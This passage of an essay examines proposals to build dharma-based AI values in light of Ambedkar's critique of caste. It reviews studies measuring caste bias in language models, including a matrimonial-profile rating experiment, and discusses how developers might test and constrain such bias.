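Manu assigns particular duties (vishesha dharma) by birth, but not all such duties depend on birth. Varshney's examples are a soldier and a doctor, whose duties come with jobs that people train for and can resign from. Medical ethics also gives doctors special duties, and it isn't mistaken for caste. Manu's Shudra can't resign, since he remains a servant even if his master frees him.

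Varshney also quotes the scholar Arti Dhand, who says that in Hindu thought individuals are "necessarily unique" and so need different codes of conduct. But Manu gives every Shudra the same occupation, regardless of individual differences. Ambedkar objected to sorting people into four varnas because each person has a different combination of abilities. If vishesha dharma did fit the individual, it would support Ambedkar against Manu.

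How easily caste gets into a system depends on how the developer teaches it. Varshney wants communities to train models on stories as well as written rules. From the story of Ekalavya, a model might learn that Drona was cruel, that a pupil owes his teacher whatever he asks, or that a tribal boy shouldn't have taken up archery. Nobody could tell which by looking at the resulting adaptation, which is a table of numbers. An auditor could, however, search Madan's coded rules for any mention of birth. Varshney objects to commandments as a Western way of expressing values, but discrimination is much easier to find in a commandment than in the moral a model learns from a story.

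Caste can also enter through the people who score a model's answers, even if they aren't priests. In a Pew survey, 64% of Indians said it was very important to stop women from marrying outside their caste, so a representative panel of Indian raters might well mark down an answer that encouraged such a marriage.

### What language models have already learned about caste

Language models learn about caste before anyone tries to teach them dharma. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2023) tested models on sentences that repeat Indian stereotypes and sentences that reverse them. GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-3.5 preferred the caste stereotype 63% to 79% of the time. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) looked for open and hidden bias in socio-cultural, economic, educational and political life. Bias scores were higher when it compared Dalits or Shudras with the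 dominant castes.

*FairI Tales* (2025) tested 14 models on 85 Indian identity groups. In negative scenarios, the models chose Dalit identities nearly 70% of the time and Brahmin ones less than 35%. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) had GPT-4 write stories about weddings and other events in Indian lives, then compared the characters with the population of each state. The "General" castes, which do not qualify for reserved jobs and college places, were overrepresented by 57 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and by 23 in Tamil Nadu, where the stories were least biased. Asking for more variety had mixed results. In Odisha it produced too many Dalits and Adivasis but too few people from the Other Backward Classes.

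Bias varies a lot between models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses questions that hint at a person's group through typical characteristics without naming it. Caste produced more implicit bias than any other dimension tested. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a mean score of 0.60, compared with 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Models can also do harm by avoiding caste. In *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026), David Sathuluri gave the same prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. When he asked for the name of a person doing manual scavenging (clearing human excrement by hand, which is illegal in India), Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname is associated with Dalit sanitation workers. When he asked for a more polished version of an email in which Rohan Kamble introduces himself as a Dalit researcher, Gemini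 deleted the word "Dalit". Sathuluri gives no sample sizes, so these examples don't show how often models respond this way. But they suggest that a developer who penalized every mention of caste could end up erasing people's chosen description of themselves.

The most detailed test is about marriage. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took 200 anonymous profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and made 25 versions of each, changing only the person's caste and income. They asked five models to rate each profile from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste who is "open to love but comes from a traditional family". The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated grooms for social acceptance, estimated after adjusting for income, education and other details.

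| Bride's caste | Brahmin groom | Kshatriya groom | Vaishya groom | Shudra groom | Dalit groom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin | 8.18 | 5.35 | 4.94 | 4.54 | 4.11 |
| Shudra | 4.91 | 5.34 | 5.29 | 8.25 | 4.81 |
| Dalit | 4.19 | 4.53 | 4.36 | 4.64 | 8.23 |

A groom's score fell far more for belonging to a different caste than for how low that caste ranked. For the Brahmin bride, a Kshatriya scored 2.83 points lower than a Brahmin, and a Dalit only 1.24 points lower than the Kshatriya. Being in the lowest income bracket instead of the highest lowered a groom's score by about half a point. Similarly, Bengali families who advertised for matches in a newspaper wanted to marry within their own caste much more than into a higher one.

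GPT-5-nano and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored a match between two castes higher, on average, when the man belonged to the higher one. The difference was 0.12 to 0.18 points for GPT-5-nano, depending on the quality it was rating, and 0.20 to 0.64 for Gemini. For GPT-5-nano it rose to between 0.35 and 0.42 when the couple were a Brahmin and a Dalit. Manu's marriage law also favors matches in which the man has the higher rank. BharatGPT, an Indian model tuned for Indian languages, also rated Dalits below average, so training a model locally does not necessarily remove caste bias.

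These ratings partly reflect the point of view the models were asked to take, as Naik and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks how a traditional Brahmin family would receive a Dalit son-in-law, "badly" may be the accurate answer. Naik and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama 4 and BharatGPT with an added instruction to ignore caste labels and refuse biased viewpoints. When Llama 4 took a man's point of view, the average gap between same-caste and cross-caste matches fell from 1.61 points to 1.08. BharatGPT's gap fell from 0.53 to 0.16 when it took a woman's point of view and did not change when it took a man's. However, the prompt still included the original request to think like someone from a traditional family, so the models had contradictory instructions.

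None of these researchers tested a model aligned with dharma. Their results show which associations models pick up from ordinary training, and dharmic training might strengthen them, weaken them or make no difference. A researcher could find out fairly cheaply by training one copy of an open model on passages about duties common to everyone and another copy on passages about duties that depend on station, then giving both the matchmaking test.

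### If another standard does the choosing

Hardly anyone who proposes a dharmic AI wants the caste rules, so they need a way to leave them out. Danika and Wiranata use Manu's rule about the king's duty but not his graded fines, and nothing in Manu justifies keeping one and dropping the other. If they drop the fines because they are unjust, they are using a standard of justice that they could have applied to rulers without Manu. Without such a standard, they have no reason to drop the fines. So drawing AI values from dharma seems either to add nothing to a standard they already have or to bring in the caste rules.

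A defender could use the common duty of non-injury as a standard from inside the tradition for rejecting the duties of varna, but he would have to decide for himself that non-injury comes first, because Manu says that injury the Veda prescribes is not injury. Narayana Guru made a similar choice in Kerala when he concluded from the unity of the self that humanity has one caste. His example shows that a Hindu can make this choice for Hindu reasons, although the texts do not require it.

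The dilemma also applies to Western philosophy. Aristotle, whose account of virtue influences much of the current discussion of an AI system's character, thought some people were slaves by nature. John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company and thought despotism a legitimate way of governing "barbarians". People still use their ideas about virtue and liberty without the rest. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Hindu sources are uniquely tainted, but the proposer still has to say what standard they are using to choose which ideas to keep. Readers also treat the sources differently. Few people feel bound to obey Aristotle, whereas the woman in Bangladesh who asked an AI for verses to suit her problems at home may have felt bound by what it gave her.

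The dilemma also assumes that people fix their standard before they open the texts. Varshney instead recommends reflective equilibrium, a method made well known by the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. For example, a developer might start with the principle that a medical chatbot should give everyone the same answer. After reading about vishesha dharma, she might decide that a frightened patient and a pathologist need different answers, and change her principle to equal concern for each user. That principle would then give her a reason to reject duties based on varna. She would have learned something from dharma without accepting all of it. But the method only makes people's beliefs consistent, so a group that begins by believing in its own superiority could finish with a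 consistent defence of caste.

Dharma might also contribute useful concepts. Manu's rule on theft punishes high-born thieves more severely on the assumption that they know better. Without the reference to birth, the rule becomes the principle that responsibility increases with knowledge, which makes sense for an AI system that knows more than its users. But courts already hold experts to a higher standard, so this principle would add little.

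Probably the best reason to use dharma is legitimacy, since people may be more willing to trust a system if they recognise its values. Ambedkar relied on this when he gave his followers the Buddha instead of a list of principles. But people's trust in dharma comes partly from their reverence for the texts, so a developer who has changed or left out parts of those texts should tell users what she changed or omitted.

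### Whose standards?

Varshney could object that treating equality as binding on everyone is the moral absolutism he finds in AI companies. Most of the authorities Ambedkar cited for his standards were Western. Varshney also cites the argument that colonial rule taught Hindus to see their moral philosophy as a religion, and that the Western idea of religion requires a single authoritative book. Ambedkar did accept that idea of religion when he called the Manusmriti the Bible of the Hindus.

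But the people who suffer from caste are Indian, and so are many who have condemned it, including the poet Ravidas around 1500. A Dalit doesn't need a European theory to object to being kept from a well. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of AI image generators, distinguishes between the fixed administrative categories that the British made out of caste and Brahmanical hierarchy, which works through relations between people. In domestic service, for example, employers almost never let lower-caste helpers look after children, and upper-caste helpers do not clean bathrooms. Getting rid of the colonial categories would not end that practice.

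Indians can also draw on a more recent text of their own, the constitution. The *AMBEDKAR* method (2025) takes its values from Articles 14 to 17, which guarantee equality before the law, forbid discrimination and abolish untouchability. A small model drafts an answer, and a larger one guided by the articles checks the draft as it appears and steers it away from biased wording. The paper reports that this reduced measured bias by up to 26%.

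A value isn't right just because it is Indian, since the Manusmriti is Indian too. Varshney himself acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify attacks on Muslims.

The decolonial objection is stronger when it concerns who chooses an AI's values. Ambedkar's critique doesn't entitle an American company to choose values for Dalits without consulting them. But Ambedkar would also have distrusted Varshney's alternative, in which values come from the community that uses the system. In November 1948 he told the Constituent Assembly that the village was "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance, narrow-mindedness and communalism", and that he was glad the draft constitution had taken the individual as its unit instead. The high-caste villagers who closed the wells to the Balais in 1928 were enforcing their community's values. Varshney says that marginalised people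 should help create shared knowledge, but he doesn't say what should happen if the rest of the community outvotes them.

### Four questions to ask

Ambedkar's criticisms suggest four questions that an outsider could ask about any system built on dharma:

- Do its answers change with birth? Someone can check by changing only the caste or surname in a request.
- Can people challenge its rules? This depends on who can change them, and on whether "this is unjust" counts as a reason.
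- Who interprets dharma for it? The developer should say who chose the texts and scored the answers, and how those people got the job.
- What do the people whom the texts rank lowest think of it? The developer should ask them before releasing it.

Treating people differently by birth is not always a sign of caste prejudice. India reserves college places for the Scheduled Castes, and Ambedkar was a leading supporter of such measures. An AI system that tells a Dalit student about a scholarship that a Brahmin can't have is giving correct advice. Anyone checking the system therefore has to ask whether a difference in treatment helps to undo the caste ranking, as reserved places do, or to preserve it, as Manu's fines did.

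Madan's assistant should hold up well against Ambedkar's objection to duties based on birth, because the limits of medical information don't depend on a user's caste. But Madan alone decided what dharma meant for it. Varshney's design makes the rules easier to challenge, since the adaptations would be in a public library that anyone could revise. Danika and Wiranata relied partly on religious leaders for their interpretation, a kind of authority Ambedkar had long criticised.

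Finding out what the people ranked lowest think is hard. Ghoshal, Brandao and Abu-Salma (2025), in *Value Alignment in the Global South*, argue that social hierarchy affects the ability of Dalits and Adivasis to work out and express their own values, so the usual ways of collecting preferences don't serve them well. A labourer who depends on a landowner might tell an interviewer that he has no objection to drinking from the separate cup the landowner keeps for him.

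Ghoshal and colleagues combine Ambedkar's ideas on social justice with the economist Amartya Sen's point that deprived people often limit their wishes to what seems possible. They also use "thick description", a method the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous, which records what people do and the circumstances that give it meaning. They want India's national AI programmes to write scenarios that fit these communities' lives and to give their members a real say in how AI systems should behave. This is more promising than a survey of abstract preferences, because a scenario can include the landowner.

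Dalits' answers may not be the ones Ambedkar would have wanted. Pew found that most Dalits, like most people in the other major caste groups, wanted to stop marriages between castes. A system that adopted the majority view among Dalits could end up telling a Dalit woman not to marry a man from another caste. The reason to ask Dalits is that they know best how caste rules affect them, but this does not give a majority of them the right to decide whom another Dalit marries.

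### May a daughter marry outside her caste?

If a father asked a chatbot that followed Manu whether his daughter may marry a man from another caste, it would have to ask for the couple's varnas. It would allow the marriage, but not recommend it, if the man's varna were higher, and forbid it if his were lower. Manu tells a father to give his daughter to a man of equal standing. If the father delays for three years after she becomes marriageable, she may choose a husband herself, but he must still be her equal (9.88–91).

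Under Varshney's approach, the system would look for a similar father and daughter in the epics. In the Mahabharata, Devayani, the daughter of the Brahmin sage Shukra, wants to marry Yayati, a Kshatriya king. Yayati objects that the marriage would mix the varnas, but Shukra absolves him of the sin and consents. The same epic tells of Savitri, whose father lets her choose her husband and accepts her choice even after he learns that the man will die within a year. But Savitri's husband is of her own varna, so a traditionalist could use her story to argue that daughters should choose freely within their caste. The answer the father got would depend on which story the system selected, and Varshney doesn't explain how it would choose.

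A chatbot that started from equality and liberty would not need to know the man's caste. It would consider the daughter, who is not part of the conversation, and whether she is an adult who has chosen freely. It could tell the father that Indian law allows the marriage, and that in 2006 the Supreme Court directed the police to protect couples in inter-caste marriages from threats and harassment.

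The principle alone doesn't settle how the chatbot should respond to the father's worries. If he is afraid that relatives will attack the couple, he first needs advice about their safety. He may also worry that nobody will marry his younger daughter. That harm could be real, since caste families do punish one another in this way, and a lecture on equality would not help him. The chatbot could say that the harm comes from other people's prejudice, and that his elder daughter should not have to give up her marriage to spare the family.

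The father might also want to know what his religion says. The chatbot can tell him that Manu forbids some of these marriages and that other Hindus have rejected such rules, without recommending that he obey Manu. It could also tell him the story of Shukra, which appeals to him as a father and might persuade a religious man who does not care what the constitution says. But the chatbot should not hide that Shukra treats the mixing of varnas as a sin that needs forgiving. A father who looked up the story later would find that out and have good reason to distrust the chatbot's other advice.

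### Rules and judgement in developers' documents

AI developers also have to decide how much to rely on fixed rules. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic generally favours judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation, but it lists a few things Claude must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has some rules that users can't override and others that are only defaults. Ambedkar similarly urged Hindus to live by principles but supported an absolute constitutional ban on untouchability. He also thought the people who live under a code should be able to amend it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reasons for their rules, but their users can't vote on them.

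The bias tests strengthen the case for some rules about caste, because a model's judgement depends on what it has learned, and models have learned to associate Dalits with low-status work and poor marriage prospects. But an instruction is only one influence on what a language model writes, and does not bind it as a law binds a restaurant owner. Llama 4 still favored same-caste matches after Naik and colleagues told it to ignore caste labels.

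A matrimonial site could enforce its rule outside the model by removing caste from the profiles before the model rates them. Surnames, diet and home towns would still hint at caste, so the company would also have to test the ratings. Removing caste won't work for the father's question, because the model has to discuss caste to help him. The developer has to rely on the model's judgement there, and can check it by asking the same question with the castes of the bride and groom reversed.
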